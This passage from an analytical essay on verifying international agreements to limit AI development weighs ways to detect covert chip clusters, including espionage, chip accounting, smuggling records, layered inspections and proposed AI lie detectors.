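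The required speed of detection depends on the type of agreement, as a discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post shows. One commenter proposed that governments destroy a large share of existing accelerators and the factories that make more. He put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and expected that other countries would then bomb it. He argued that both governments would know this, so neither would try. A 70% chance of discovery over a ten-year project corresponds to a hazard of about 0.12 a year, more than twice the illustrative value for operation. He gave no evidence for the 70% figure, though it is within the range that the history of hidden nuclear sites makes plausible.

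Published failure rates do not support the same commenter's view that most accelerators fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that could not buy more. At an annual replacement rate of 3%, 74% of a cluster's accelerators would still work after ten years, and at 9%, 39% would. But H100s have been in use for only about four years, so no data exist on how they behave after a decade, and failures could become much more common as they age.

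He also suggested that a covert project would have to reveal itself when it used what it had built. A hidden AI that designed weapons or robots would still need factories, which outsiders could see more easily in a world with little advanced computing. This evidence would come from a third phase, after construction and training, when the owner would already have the model.

One of Plan A's authors replied that 100,000 hidden accelerators, the number in the reference facility, would give a government little advantage under Plan A but might give it one after a full halt. Under Plan A, declared data centres keep growing and stay far ahead of a small hidden one. After a halt, a hidden project could spend years improving its algorithms without competition. He imagined one making a ten- to hundredfold gain since 2030 and coming within a few years of automating its research.

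The size of site that an agency has to find therefore depends on the agreement. To protect a full halt, the agency would need to find clusters as small as the reference facility, or smaller. Under Plan A, it could perhaps tolerate missing the reference facility and concentrate on larger projects, which are easier to see.

### Counting chips instead of finding buildings

Some people think governments should worry less about locating sites and more about accounting for chips. Alexander presents this as the foundation of Plan A. A few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, design the chips, and a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them. The US and Chinese governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through customer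 records. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors could see how they were used.

The untracked 1.5% is three times the supplement's median of 0.5%, but close to the top of its range, 1.4%. Alexander may be using a cautious bound where the supplement gives a central estimate, so the difference need not reflect a disagreement about the evidence.

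Chip accounting avoids the 300 false leads, because an auditor can compare the chips made with those at known sites without examining any warehouses. It also gives early warning, because chips go missing before a cluster can use them.

Current records are far from this standard. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total AI computing at the end of 2025. Its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the 20.2 million advanced chips it counted worldwide, if the two counts use comparable units. That is twice the share that Plan A expects to remain untracked, although Plan A assumes much stricter controls than exist today.

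Only a small part of the smuggling appears in trade records. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the price of $23,750 per accelerator used earlier, that would buy about 560 H100s, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. Indictments and press investigations have documented far more. C4ADS also found restricted chips bundled into larger contracts worth millions of dollars, so an auditor who searched for chip purchases by name could miss them.

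Even complete sales records might not show who controls the chips. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose imports investigators could not fully match to its sites, imported $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ownership is complicated and may have ties to China, so an invoice could correctly name Megaspeed without showing who was using the chips.

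Even a 1% error in the accounts of a world stock of 20.2 million chips would amount to 202,000 chips, enough for two reference facilities. Owners could also report diverted chips as broken, as they could with location checks. At a failure rate of 3% a year, they would write off about 600,000 chips annually. Inspectors could make the accounts more reliable by watching owners destroy broken chips, which would be a large but fairly simple job.

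Accounting also cannot locate missing chips. A gap of 100,000 chips is a good reason to search for a site, but it does not show which country the chips are in or whether they are sitting unused in a warehouse. Operational signs become much more useful when records narrow the search. If a missing consignment last appeared in the records of a region with 500 candidate buildings, a sign with the earlier error rates would produce five false leads rather than 300, and each lead would have a 15% chance of being the cluster.

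### Relying on several methods at once

Baker and colleagues, and MIRI in its draft treaty, avoid choosing between these approaches. They combine chip tracking, satellite images, inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for informants, so that an owner would have to defeat all of them. Suppose that five methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a site over its lifetime. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be:

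1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

However, a government can defeat several of these methods with a single order that silences a utility, keeps inspectors out and confines technicians to the site. If that happened in a third of cases and the methods were otherwise independent, the combined chance of detection would fall to 55%. Adding a sixth domestic method would help less than adding one that the government cannot control, such as another country's satellites or a foreign supplier's records.

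Plan A also expresses hope that AI will provide new methods. Larsen is especially interested in lie detectors and in ways for AI systems to audit a facility without revealing its secrets. A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more valuable, since inspectors could ask officials and senior engineers directly whether a hidden cluster existed. Larsen acknowledges that such a tool has drawbacks, and wants it to be developed openly so that no single company or government can control it. It would work only on people inspectors could reach, and a government running a secret cluster could refuse to make them available.
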